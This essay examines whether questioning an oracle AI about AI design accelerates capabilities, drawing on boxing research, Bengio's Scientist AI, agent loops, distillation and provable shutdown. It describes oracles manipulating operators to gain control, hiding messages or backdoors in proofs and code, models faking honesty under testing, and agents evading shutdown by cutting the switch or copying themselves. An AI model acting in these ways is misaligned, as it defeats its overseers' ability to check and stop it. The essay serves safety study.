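# Asking an Oracle AI How to Build AI: Answers That Speed Up Capabilities Research

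## What an oracle is and why questions about AI design are a special case

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It sends no emails, runs no programs and controls no machinery. Its operators, the people or organisation that put questions to it, read the answers and decide what to do. Researchers proposed oracles to get much of the benefit of a very intelligent machine with less of the danger. The operators would have good reason to ask an oracle, "How can we train our next model with a tenth of the computing power?"

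The potential savings alone would tempt the operators to ask the question. In a 2026 interview with Yoshua Bengio on the podcast 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin put AI companies' combined spending on construction and training runs at hundreds of billions of dollars. The question also sounds harmless because it mentions no weapon or victim. But a correct answer would help not only with the operators' next oracle but also anyone who wanted to train an agent, meaning an AI that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps. The operators settled for an oracle because they did not trust an agent without an oracle's limits on action, yet the answer to their question could cut the computing bill for such an agent by nine tenths.

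### The 2012 proposal

The standard treatment of the oracle idea is *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012). They begin by observing that nothing obvious stops machine intelligence at the human level. A superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability across nearly all intellectual work, would have great power to steer the future, and its goals might be flawed. Getting the goals right had proved harder than researchers expected, so they examined a narrower approach, an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They hoped that an AI too dangerous to set free might be safe enough to consult.

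LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom and summarizes what the 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* covers: physical confinement, ways to check an oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming an AI to do nothing except answer, and the chance that a clever oracle manipulates the people who talk to it. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

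Most of the early debate was about the oracle itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, doubted that a system could only answer questions. According to LessWrong, he reasoned that a system must select correct beliefs from a vast number of wrong ones, and that this selection is a process with a goal. More computing hardware would help the system reach that goal, so even an oracle could have a reason to seize some.

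Even if Yudkowsky is wrong, or engineers find a way around his objection, and the oracle gives true answers and does nothing else, asking it how to train AI more cheaply is just as much of a problem, because the trouble comes from the answer being correct. Preventing the oracle from lying or scheming would not solve this.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the main current version of the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates cause-and-effect theories that would explain the observations it is given, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

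The world model weighs its theories by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The left side is the probability of the theory given the data. The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second is the prior, which shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so it favours short theories. If each extra bit halves the prior and two theories fit the data equally well, a theory that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable.

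The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. Ideally this is an average over all the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

Nobody could list every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average of their predictions. The averaging is meant for safety. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will kill people, the output reflects that risk. An ordinary network might settle on either theory and report its prediction with confidence. The machine carries nothing over from one query to the next and has no lasting goals.

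Bengio and colleagues note the resemblance to earlier work on oracles, and Bengio called his predictors "safe oracles, basically" in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Their design differs from the 2012 work in which parts of agency it limits. Their 2025 paper describes agency in terms of three properties, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (the capacity to acquire knowledge and reason with it). They hold that an AI needs all three to pose the risk of humans losing control. The older kind of confinement limits only affordances. The Scientist AI is supposed to have few affordances and no goals, while its intelligence may grow without limit.

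Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. The nonprofit announced its launch in June 2025 (LawZero, 2025), and its later publications have refined the design and renamed its parts. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes an "estimator" of probabilities paired with a "generator" that proposes hypotheses and arguments. The generator is allowed to produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the estimator judges them before they have any effect.

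The formal safety case came in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the parts Predictor and Explainer and put two requirements on training. Developers must label the data so that "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" stays distinct from "the Earth is flat". And no training signal may depend on what happens in the world after the system gives an answer, so that training never rewards an answer for its effects. Under these and further assumptions the paper proves a bound:

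probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks at any given level of training error, and C is the factor by which training could raise that share. The paper argues that both are small: serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and nothing in training pushes towards them. It also contrasts its method with older oracle research, which tried to contain a finished superintelligence. The aim is to train the AI inside the box so that it never develops preferences.

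The proof depends on its assumptions, and the system it describes does not yet exist in full. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million in funding.

For AI-design questions, the scope of the guarantee matters more than its strength. The safety case covers hidden goals inside the Predictor, but not people using an honest Predictor to do harm, or the safety of agents that people build on top of one. Yet helping with AI design is one of the project's purposes. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues list three main uses for a Scientist AI: speeding up science, checking the actions of other AIs, and serving as a research tool for building still smarter AIs more safely.

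A machine that returns only probabilities can do this work. Its operators could write down a hundred candidate training methods, or have the generator propose them, and ask how likely each one is to match the old model's performance at a tenth of the cost. They could then use the method with the highest probability.

### Three kinds of AI-design question

An AI-design question is any question whose answer would help someone build, train or deploy an AI system. These questions fall roughly into three kinds.

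**Architecture.** A neural network is a large arrangement of simple calculating units. Its architecture is the plan of that arrangement, including how many layers there are, how information passes between them, and what the network can store and look up. An operator might ask, "What design would let a model work on a year-long project without losing track of the early months?" The answers transfer easily from one sort of AI to another. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI can use whatever architecture works best, and that the industry's progress on memory and continual learning would carry straight over to it. He presented this as an advantage of his project because it keeps costs down. The transfer presumably works in the other direction too, so a better memory design that came out of an oracle would also fit an agent.

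**Training efficiency.** The question about a tenth of the computing power belongs here. A network contains billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. Training is the long process of running examples through the network, measuring the error and nudging the numbers so that the error shrinks. Every nudge costs arithmetic, and the total amount of arithmetic is the physical compute of the training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a method gets out of each unit of that arithmetic, relative to some older method. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

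effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a laboratory's present method needs 10²⁶ operations to train a certain model, and the oracle's answer cuts this to 10²⁵. The laboratory can now train the same model with a tenth of the computation, or use the full 10²⁶ operations to train one that would previously have needed 10²⁷. Real gains are less tidy, since a technique that helps a small model may help a large one more, or hardly at all. But the answer matters beyond the laboratory that asked for it. Without anyone having to buy new chips, it raises what the best-equipped developers can build and lowers the price of entry for everyone else who learns the method.

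In questions about **agent design**, the operators ask how to turn a model into something that acts. They might ask, "What would let our model run an online shop for a month without supervision?" The answer might describe a training scheme that rewards finished tasks, or it might describe scaffolding, which is ordinary software that repeatedly queries a model and carries out its responses, so that the model and software together behave as an agent.

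These kinds overlap. An architecture that needs less arithmetic also makes training more efficient, and better memory is a large part of what makes an agent useful. The three properties of agency help to sort them. Answers about agent design supply the affordances and goals that an oracle lacks, and answers about architecture and training supply intelligence. Answers that supply only intelligence are also a concern, even though they don't mention agents. The leading AI companies already put most of their effort into building general-purpose agents, as Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025, so a laboratory that learned only how to train a more intelligent model could readily add affordances and goals.

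### How an AI recipe differs from a weapon recipe

Many answers from an oracle could do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways to misuse a Scientist AI. A user could ask for something destructive, such as the design of a biological weapon or a propaganda campaign. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having other software carry out each answer.

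If an oracle gives out a weapon recipe, people may die, possibly a great many. But the oracle gains no new powers, its operators can still refuse the next question or switch it off, and the weapon does not make plans. The arrangement meant to keep a superintelligence in check is still in place, even though it failed to prevent a crime.

If an oracle gives instructions for building an AI, people can use them to build a second system that has none of the oracle's limits. This system may have internet access, a memory and goals of its own, and if the instructions are good, it may be at least as intelligent as the oracle. The oracle's limits still hold, but they don't protect anyone from the new system. The instructions can also reach people who never agreed to any limits.

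Answers about AI design differ in kind from answers about weapons, but they aren't always worse. A tip that saves two per cent of a training budget matters far less than a recipe for a pandemic. Turning a better training method into a working agent may also take a lot of engineering, and human researchers already look for better training methods without an oracle's help.

AI-design questions are also hard to recognise as dangerous. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI might be safe for public use if users could ask only about facts and could not ask how agents would behave. Both restrictions would allow the question "Would a network trained by this method reach the same accuracy with a tenth of the computation?" Fornasiere and colleagues would also have another copy of the system screen out queries whose answers are likely to cause significant harm. To screen this question,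 the copy would have to forecast what people will build with the training method, perhaps years later and in another laboratory.

The operators have three options. They can refuse to ask AI-design questions because they think the answers would lead back to the agents they meant to avoid. They can ask on purpose, hoping the oracle will show them how to build a safe successor before someone else builds a dangerous one. Or they can allow some of these questions and block the rest, using rules, votes or automatic filters.

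The choice depends on three disputed issues, and because no laboratory runs a superintelligent oracle, today's AI systems provide evidence only by analogy. Allowing some questions makes sense only if knowledge that makes AI safer can be separated from knowledge that makes it more capable, which may be hard. The case for refusing is weaker if an oracle's answers would give human researchers only what they would have found themselves a few months later. Any policy of restraint, whether total or partial, also has to be one that operators can keep to while competing with rivals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a company which put safety first and held back a dangerous model would expect to drop out of the race, and operators who decline to ask about cheaper training would likewise fear losing to rivals who do ask.

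## The case against asking: how an answer becomes an unrestricted agent

By 2005, critics of the oracle idea had noticed that people might use an oracle to build the kind of AI it was supposed to replace. Michael Wilson, on a mailing list, called it naive to let the public, or even a circle of experts, question an oracle. He expected it would not be long before "some fool asks one how to build a seed AI" (an AI designed to improve itself) that would serve the fool's own goals. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, quoted the complaint and replied that the operators would obviously have to limit the right to ask. He added that without an oracle, an unwise asker would presumably build an unsafe AI directly.

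Wilson was worried about who would be asking. He thought that cautious researchers who used an oracle in secret would probably reduce the overall risk. The full argument against AI-design questions applies to the cautious researchers too:

1. The operators chose an oracle because they could not make an equally capable agent safe.
2. A correct answer to an AI-design question lets them, or someone else, build a capable agent.
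3. The answer does not bring a matching ability to make that agent safe.
4. So by asking, the operators help to create the danger that they built the oracle to avoid.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim about the operators' motives is fairly well supported. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, gives a reason to expect a safe oracle to be much easier to build than a safe agent. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis would each want a "safe" agent to act on their own values, and a full description of anyone's values is very long. But they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Similarly, in his 2005 message, Bostrom sketched an oracle's task in a sentence (find the most accurate answer within five seconds, using these circuits and these sources, and print ten pages),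 and he thought it would be harder to specify the task of remaking the world as humanity would want it.

Still, a safe oracle might need most of the same work as a safe agent. The companion paper concedes that anyone who could give an oracle fully friendly goals could most likely design a friendly agent too, and so wouldn't need the oracle. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that an oracle that makes plans and an agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside, since both need a model of the world and some way of locating the user within it. If he is right, operators with a safe oracle may be closer to a safe agent than they think, depending on how they made the oracle safe. Operators who rely on walls and air gaps learn nothing from them about giving an agent good goals, and the Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals.

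Whether a correct answer leads to a capable agent depends on the oracle and the question. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An oracle that could outdo them, he argued, would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Such an oracle could plausibly improve on existing AI methods too. But an oracle might design excellent drugs and have nothing useful to offer on general intelligence, particularly if better learning methods come only from long trial and error, which a boxed system cannot carry out. Someone with a correct answer about training also still needs chips, data and engineers.

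The weakest premise is that the answer doesn't equally help the operators make the agent safe. This is usually true of a single answer, because a method for cheaper training contains nothing about which goals the trained model will end up with. But the operators can also ask how to make the agent safe. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that this offers no shortcut, because building an oracle that could answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would be as hard as building a friendly AI.

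This argument works well against asking one enormous question, but less well against asking a series of small ones. For example, answering "Does this training method make models more likely to deceive their testers?" doesn't require a complete theory of right and wrong. An oracle also probably doesn't have to share good values to describe them. A predictor could learn what people judge to be right much as it learns other facts about people.

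The premise is still partly right, because capability answers are easier to check than safety answers. Engineers can try out a cheaper training method on a small model and measure the error, but a method for making agents safe could pass every test they think of and fail only once an agent has real power. Operators who fully trusted their oracle could skip the checking, but that is a lot to assume. A more defensible version of the premise is that the operators, or whoever else learns the answers, will probably be able to use the capability answer before they can rely on the safety one.

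The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that, without the answer, the agent would arrive later or not at all. Bostrom's remark about unwise askers addresses this assumption. If someone is about to build an unsafe agent anyway, one more answer from an oracle may change little.

### Following the recipe

The most direct route from answer to agent is for the operators to build what the oracle describes. The question "How can we train our next model with a tenth of the computing power?" could end in a running agent after eight stages, and at each of them somebody could still stop:

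1. A researcher drafts the question. The operators can decide not to send it.
2. The oracle returns a training method. A reviewer or a guardrail can withhold it before any engineer reads it.
3. Engineers try the method on a small model, which costs little. The operators can shelve the result, and at this point perhaps a dozen people know that it works.
4. Managers approve a full-sized training run. On the old budget they can now afford ten times the effective compute. They can turn the run down, pocket the savings, or train another oracle instead.
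5. The run goes on for weeks or months. Staff can test the half-trained model and halt the run if its abilities alarm them.
6. The finished network predicts text well but pursues nothing in particular. Engineers train it further, rewarding it for completed tasks, and this gives it something like goals. They can leave this out and keep a predictor.
7. Engineers write scaffolding that lets the model browse the internet, store notes and run programs. They can withhold any of these.
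8. The agent starts work. People can approve its actions one at a time, watch it, or shut it down.

The eight chances to stop differ greatly in value. If the operators never send the question, or destroy the answer unread, nobody gets the method from them. Once engineers have tested the method, they know it, and a manager who refuses the full-sized run stops only that laboratory. Stopping later also means giving up more. At first, the operators only have to leave a question unsent. By the fourth stage, the laboratory has to leave expensive chips idle while rivals use theirs, and by the eighth it may have to withdraw a product from paying customers.

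The dangerous decisions also no longer look like decisions about the oracle. Leading AI companies routinely train models on rewarded tasks and connect them to tools. The engineers who do this may not know where the training method came from, and would have little reason to ask.

### Cheaper training for everyone

Even if the operators never build an agent themselves, the answer they receive could still lead to one, because a training method works for anyone who learns it. The method could spread through a published paper, an employee who changes jobs, or theft. The group that uses it would not need an oracle or have to know that one was involved.

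Consider a dangerous system that costs $1 billion to train by the old method, a sum that four groups in the world can afford. The oracle's answer cuts the cost to $100 million, and now forty groups can afford it. If each group has a chance p of releasing an unsafe agent, and the groups act independently, the chance that at least one of n groups does so is:

P(at least one unsafe agent) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

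With p at 5 per cent, the result is about 19 per cent for four groups and 87 per cent for forty. These figures are invented, and real groups are not independent, since they copy one another and many answer to the same governments. But the pattern is robust enough to worry about. A saving can greatly raise the total risk without making any single system more dangerous.

The newcomers may also be worse prepared. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky observed that politicians can launch nuclear weapons they could never have invented, and he was uneasy about people using superhuman capabilities that no human could have invented. A group that gets a cheaper training method from somebody else misses the years of experiments in which it would have seen many models go wrong.

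But cheaper training would also help safety researchers with small budgets, who could then study large models of their own. So even on the invented figures, the jump from 19 to 87 per cent is not the whole effect.

### Putting the oracle in a loop

An oracle can also become part of an agent without anyone training a new model. Bengio and colleagues warn of this in their own proposal as the second misuse, and they add that a user could do it inadvertently.

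For an online shop, the software might work like this:

1. It writes a query that contains the goal (keep the shop profitable for a month), the present state of the shop, and a record of everything done so far.
2. It lists some possible next actions, such as reordering stock, cutting a price or refunding a customer, and obtains from the oracle the probability that an excellent manager would take each one.
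3. It carries out the most probable action.
4. It adds the outcome to the record and goes back to the first step.

The oracle itself still reports probabilities, has no stake in the shop, and retains nothing from a query after answering it. But the combined system also has a goal in the query text, software that can act, and a growing record that serves as a memory. Bengio and colleagues note that the way to convert the Scientist AI into an agent would be to feed its outputs and new observations back into the next query.

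Turning a model that answers questions into an agent takes very little code. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the loop for a robot: software gathers the context, a model picks one action, and the software executes it and appends the result. The control flow takes a few lines, and AI coding tools use the same one. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* contains an older example. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had sketched a "tool AI" modelled on Google Maps that would show people plans and let them decide whether to act. His program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes, and keeps the action with the best score. Its last line is a command to report that action to the user. A programmer who replaced "report" with "execute" and ran the program repeatedly would have an agent.

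Today's systems provide evidence only by analogy, because their models have already been trained as agents, but this evidence does suggest that people will write the loop if they can. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to a one-line program that Geoffrey Huntley published in July 2025, which restarted a coding model with the same prompt over and over. By June 2026 Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding tool Claude Code, was saying that he no longer prompted the model himself and that his job was to write the loops that did. Lulla and colleagues found such loops in only 217 of the 36,710 software repositories they searched, or about 0.6 per cent, so the practice was still far less common than discussion of it suggested.

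Running a model in an agent loop can also make it more capable. Lulla and colleagues cite a March 2024 report by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, in which GPT-4 solved 67.0 per cent of a set of programming problems when it answered directly, without worked examples. GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor, solved up to 95.1 per cent of them inside an agent loop. Someone who puts an oracle in a loop may therefore get more out of it than its direct answers would suggest.

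Operators might hope to stay safe by automating the questions but not the actions. Whether such a system still counts as an oracle depends on the definition. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle agentic if it has autonomous control over how it pursues a goal or has access to an environment. A system that breaks a goal into parts, generates its own follow-up queries and decides when to stop would qualify as agentic, even without access to an environment. By the three-property test of Bengio and colleagues, the same system would be less worrying until somebody acts on its output.

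But somebody probably will act on it, and Bengio and colleagues see a problem with plans themselves. If operators ask for a plan and take one the system rates as highly probable, the search may behave much like the reward-seeking training they were trying to avoid. And if the goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the plan may exploit a loophole in them.

### Training another model on the answers

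Every answer an oracle gives is also a potential training example. In distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They put a question X to the teacher, record the probability it gives to each possible answer Y, and adjust the student to reduce this quantity:

loss = − Σ P_teacher(Y | X) × log P_student(Y | X)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Engineers minimize this loss over many questions, and the student learns to answer as the teacher would, including on some questions the teacher was never asked.

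An oracle that reports probabilities would make a good teacher. A medical record marked "pneumonia" gives a student one fact, whereas an answer of 70 per cent pneumonia, 25 per cent bronchitis and 5 per cent heart failure also indicates how easily a doctor could confuse the three.

None of the questions has to mention AI. Training a student model on a few million answers about medicine, contract law and bridge design could give it much of the oracle's general ability to reason. Engineers can then reward the student for completing tasks and connect it to tools. A filter for dangerous subjects would not flag any of the answers, because each one is harmless on its own.

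Bengio and colleagues themselves suggest distillation as a way to make science safer. They would use it to produce narrow AIs that know only one field but inherit some of the Scientist AI's ability to generalise. The engineers keep these students narrow through their choice of questions, and someone who wanted a broad student would choose broad questions.

How much ability a model would gain from training on an oracle's answers is uncertain and depends heavily on how much the oracle outputs. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" to slow down any attempt to manipulate its operators. The restriction would also leave the model being trained with very little to learn from. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so a thousand answers carry no more information than 200 characters of plain text. The restriction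 would do much less to stop the oracle from helping its operators choose a training method. If they have a hundred candidate methods, seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the best one.

### Why the oracle's safety stays with the oracle

Getting a design from a safe oracle does not make the new system safe. If the oracle is honest and wants nothing, it has no motive to hide a trap in the design, which is an advantage over getting the design from an untrustworthy agent.

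The properties that make an oracle safe do not carry over to a system built from its answers. Confinement depends on the oracle's hardware and connections, the Scientist AI's lack of goals is supposed to result from how its developers train it, and honesty means that the oracle's answers match the facts. Engineers who follow an oracle's design start with a new network with random weights and a training signal of their own choosing. If that signal rewards completed tasks, the new system will learn to complete tasks by whatever means worked in training.

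Participants in one forum exchange asked whether an oracle becomes an agent when people act on its answers. One thought it clearly does not. An agent picks its outputs to bring about some result, so it picks different ones if people plan to resist, whereas a working oracle gives the true answer whatever people mean to do with it. Another participant pointed out that people will mostly use an oracle's answers in obvious ways, such as asking what code to put in their robot and then putting it there. This participant asked whether an oracle trained only to be truthful could end up steering the world that way.

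Both seem to be right, but about different machines. If the operators ask, "Which program would make this robot clear the warehouse fastest?", the true answer is a program that chooses the robot's movements to clear the warehouse as fast as possible. The oracle itself has no goal for the warehouse and would have named the slowest program if asked for it. The goal of speed came from the question, and once the engineers install the program, the robot pursues it. If the fastest program shoves people aside, a truthful oracle will still name it, because the question didn't exclude programs that do that.

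The participant who defended oracles accepted that a scaffolded loop could produce dangerous agency, but was much less worried about an oracle that only writes plans. Code for a robot is worse than a plan in one respect, because a person following a plan reads each step and can refuse to carry it out, while a robot runs its program without further input from the person or the oracle.

### The reply that a design is not yet a system

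Defenders of asking point out that an answer is only information. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes the process they have in mind, in which people train an AI, ask it many questions, review the answers and put into practice the ones they like. For example, a model might sort chemical structures into likely and unlikely drugs, and doctors would then run the trials and decide what to give their patients. On this view, a design for an agent harms nobody until someone decides to build it, and that person is to blame for the harm and could have prevented it.

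The reply correctly rules out the crude version of the self-defeat argument, on which asking is as bad as building, and the eight stages between the question about cheaper training and a running agent are real opportunities to stop. But it wrongly treats the decision to build as independent of the decision to ask. People ask how to train a model cheaply because they intend to train one. The drug comparison also makes AI development look more safeguarded than it is. A promising molecule has to get through clinical trials before doctors can prescribe it, whereas engineers can use a promising training method the same afternoon.

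There is also some reason to doubt that human review will last. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky noted that most software never asks for permission. Computers reallocate memory without checking with their owners, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. He also admitted that he had not managed to say precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion. Fourteen years later, Lulla and colleagues quoted programmers who described overnight loops that propose more code changes than a team can read, until tired reviewers become a "rubber stamp". These are comments from a discussion thread, not measurements, but the complaint is plausible.

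Even attentive reviewers can object only to what they understand. Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that names a DNA sequence and says the resulting protein will cure cancer, but nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as described. A new AI architecture could be just as opaque. Engineers could see that it learns faster without being able to tell what else it would do.

The need for human choice therefore gives more protection on some routes than on others. It protects most when the operators follow a recipe themselves, because the work takes months and many people have to agree to it. It protects less when a cheaper method spreads, because everyone who learns the method chooses separately and a single reckless group is enough to build an unrestricted agent. It protects least when someone writes software that runs the oracle in a loop, because that person chooses once and the software then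 carries out each answer without anyone's approval.

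## The case for asking: using an oracle to design safe successors

An oracle that could design a dangerous agent could perhaps design a safe one, and for some researchers this is among the best reasons to have an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested three such requests. The operators could ask for a version of friendly AI (an AI whose goals are good for people) that is simple enough for humans to check. They could ask what extra security precautions to take. They could also have the oracle examine less intelligent AIs before release and certify whether they are safe.

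A successor is any AI system that people build with the help of the oracle's answers, and the aim is to make it safe. The less of an answer the operators can check, the more they have to trust the oracle. They can verify a proof, for example, without relying on the oracle's honesty. For the parts they can't check, they need the oracle to be both honest and right.

### Whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible

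Bengio and colleagues start one step earlier, by asking whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe. This question opens their discussion of the third use they list for a Scientist AI, as a research tool for building smarter AIs. There may be fundamental reasons why nobody can design such an agent, especially as computing power grows. If someone can, the scientists would then ask how, whether the assurances could be guarantees or only probabilities, and whether some path of research offers strong assurance at every step.

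Much of the system's work would be choosing experiments for humans to run. Bengio and colleagues would favour experiments with a high information gain, which is the amount by which the outcome should reduce uncertainty about the competing theories:

information gain = H(theory) − average H(theory | outcome)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose scientists think a kind of safety training is equally likely to keep working or to wear off as models grow, so H is 1 bit. In one experiment, a large model has a 90 per cent chance of passing a test if the training lasts and a 10 per cent chance if it wears off. Either result leaves the scientists 90 per cent sure of one theory, a gain of about 0.53 bits. If the chances were 60 and 40 per cent, the gain would be about 0.03 bits, and the experiment would hardly be worth running. Until somebody builds a superintelligent agent, though,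 every such experiment has to use a weaker one, and scientists can only use theory to extend the results to a superintelligent one.

AI companies already have agents capable of doing this research. Bengio and colleagues prefer a non-agentic adviser because an agent with its own goals might propose code with back doors that no reviewer could find, and the successor would then serve the agent's goals. Bengio made the same point to Wiblin when he urged AI companies not to let untrusted AIs design the next generation, since current models can often tell when someone is testing them and may only be pretending to be honest.

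Confining an AI to answering questions doesn't remove this problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warn that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users to gain control over the world. *An AI-in-a-box success model* describes an extreme case, in which an oracle would rather have another AI rule the world than have its operators rule it, so all its answers, including any AI designs, are unhelpful and manipulative. The argument for asking an oracle to design AI therefore requires one with no preference about what happens next, which the Scientist AI's developers are trying to build.

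Even an oracle like that could give bad advice. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues leave out harm from honest mistakes, and they measure safety against what the available evidence supports, which may differ from the truth. If the data contain no evidence of how a new kind of agent fails, an honest predictor will underrate the danger. In a forum discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one critic suggested that several models of the world might fit the data equally well but give different answers, and that people could not tell whether a superintelligent system was picking among them for its own purposes. A defender replied that the training signal matters most, since a system that learns over years from a company's stock price will almost certainly become a powerful agent, while one whose training ignores the effects of its outputs is much less likely to. The reply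 doesn't rule out the critic's scenario, but it supports preferring the predictor to an agent as an adviser.

The 2025 paper also argues that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. Hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, or somebody could use an uncontrolled superintelligence as a geopolitical threat, and treaties can reduce these risks but not eliminate them. This is the weaker of the two reasons. An oracle could also help human defenders directly, for instance by finding flaws in their software before an attacker does. An agent is necessary only if the attack moves too fast for people to respond, and it helps only if it is ready in time.

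### The objection that the plan ends in an agent anyway

If this plan succeeds, somebody ends up running a superintelligent agent, which is what the operators built an oracle to avoid. Bengio accepts this. He objects to agents with goals that nobody chose, not to agency itself. His *Introducing LawZero* already listed designing safe agents as an aim, and in 2026 he told Wiblin that he had worked out how to get one from the predictor. The agent would put the question "What is the probability that this action will achieve the user's goal and the safety goal?" to the predictor and choose its actions by the answers. This is close to the loop that runs an online shop, with a safety condition added to the query and a modified training method that he thinks will extend the predictor's guarantees to the agent.

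However, the published safety case covers only the predictor, so the guarantee for the agent is still only Bengio's claim. He also concedes that the guarantee would not stop someone from removing the guardrail or telling the agent to look after itself.

Another reply, from Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), is that the successor can be a second oracle. If the first one isn't powerful enough, the operators can ask it how to build a better one and make the changes themselves. They could also ask it how to build a safe agent, but Byrnes preferred to stop at oracles. He thought outside auditors could at least hope to verify compliance with a rule that advanced AIs may only put pixels on a screen, whereas a rule about how cautious an agent must be would be vague. He also worried that a rogue employee could make a safe agent dangerous by deleting the code that makes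 it ask permission.

Byrnes marked the post as low-confidence, and in 2022 he added that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. But the rogue employee is still a problem for anyone who wants to ask an oracle to design a safe agent, because a design for a safe superintelligent agent contains most of a design for an unsafe one.

### A training method with a proof of shutdown

Suppose the operators ask, "How can we train an agent so that it provably accepts shutdown?" A complete answer would have four parts:

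1. **A definition of accepting shutdown.** It might require that, in every situation s in some set S, P(agent stops within 10 seconds | shutdown signal, s) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is a tiny number.
2. **A training method**, with the architecture, the data, the training signal and the code.
3. **A list of assumptions**, for example that training brings the error below a stated limit, that the chips work correctly, and that the agent never meets a situation outside S.
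4. **A proof** that any agent which the method produces under these assumptions meets the definition.

The proof would be the hardest part for the oracle to supply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that proving anything about the safety of neural networks is difficult because they are highly non-linear statistical models of often chaotic processes, such as human behaviour. Most projects that aim for principled guarantees either avoid neural networks or add assumptions that take them far from the standard training recipe. The paper mentions one line of work, on POST agents, that aims specifically at agents that don't resist shutdown. A superintelligent oracle might find a safety proof for an ordinary network, but it might also return an unfamiliar kind of agent that is easy to prove things about but not very useful.

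People could check much of the answer. If the oracle writes the proof in a formal language, a small program can verify every step, even if there are a million. Humans would have to read the definition and the assumptions, which might fill a few pages. Engineers could also train a small agent by the method and try to shut it down. If it shuts down in all of n independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because an agent with failure rate p passes every trial with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. Ten thousand trials without a failure would put the rate below 0.03 per cent, but only for situations like the ones in the trials.

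The operators would have to take the assumptions largely on trust, because they can't inspect every situation the agent will meet over ten years. They could ask the oracle how likely a full-sized agent is to stay within S, and it might answer 97 per cent, but they couldn't confirm the figure independently. They would also have to trust the rest of the design, since the proof covers only shutdown. An agent could behave as the proof requires and still do great harm before anyone tried to shut it down.

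In the comments on *Contest*, a 2019 post that invited good questions for oracles, one participant pointed out that it is easy to hide messages in a formally correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. Another suggested demanding the shortest possible proof. An ordinary program would check that no shorter proof exists, and humans would never see the argument showing this. This would leave less room for a message, but it is probably impractical for long proofs.

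### Who defines "safe"

The example's definition of shutdown is flawed. An agent could meet it by cutting the wire to the switch so that the signal never arrives, or by starting a copy of itself elsewhere before it stops. The operators could add that the agent must not make a shutdown signal less likely. But an agent that does its job well also makes the signal less likely, because its owners have less reason to send it. Someone has to decide which ways of avoiding shutdown count as resistance, and the proof checker can't decide that for them. A forum commenter made a more general objection to requests for friendly AI, which is that the oracle won't know what the operators mean because the operators don't know either.

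One way around this is to ask for a much narrower property, such as "accepts shutdown" instead of "does what is good for people". Operators can define much of it by collecting cases like the cut wire, and an oracle can help find them. The operators could write ten definitions and ask the oracle about each one, "How likely is an agent that satisfies this to do something we would call resisting shutdown?" Bengio and colleagues propose something similar for vague safety rules in general. Their system would estimate the probability that an action breaks at least one plausible interpretation of a rule, and reject the action if that probability is too high.

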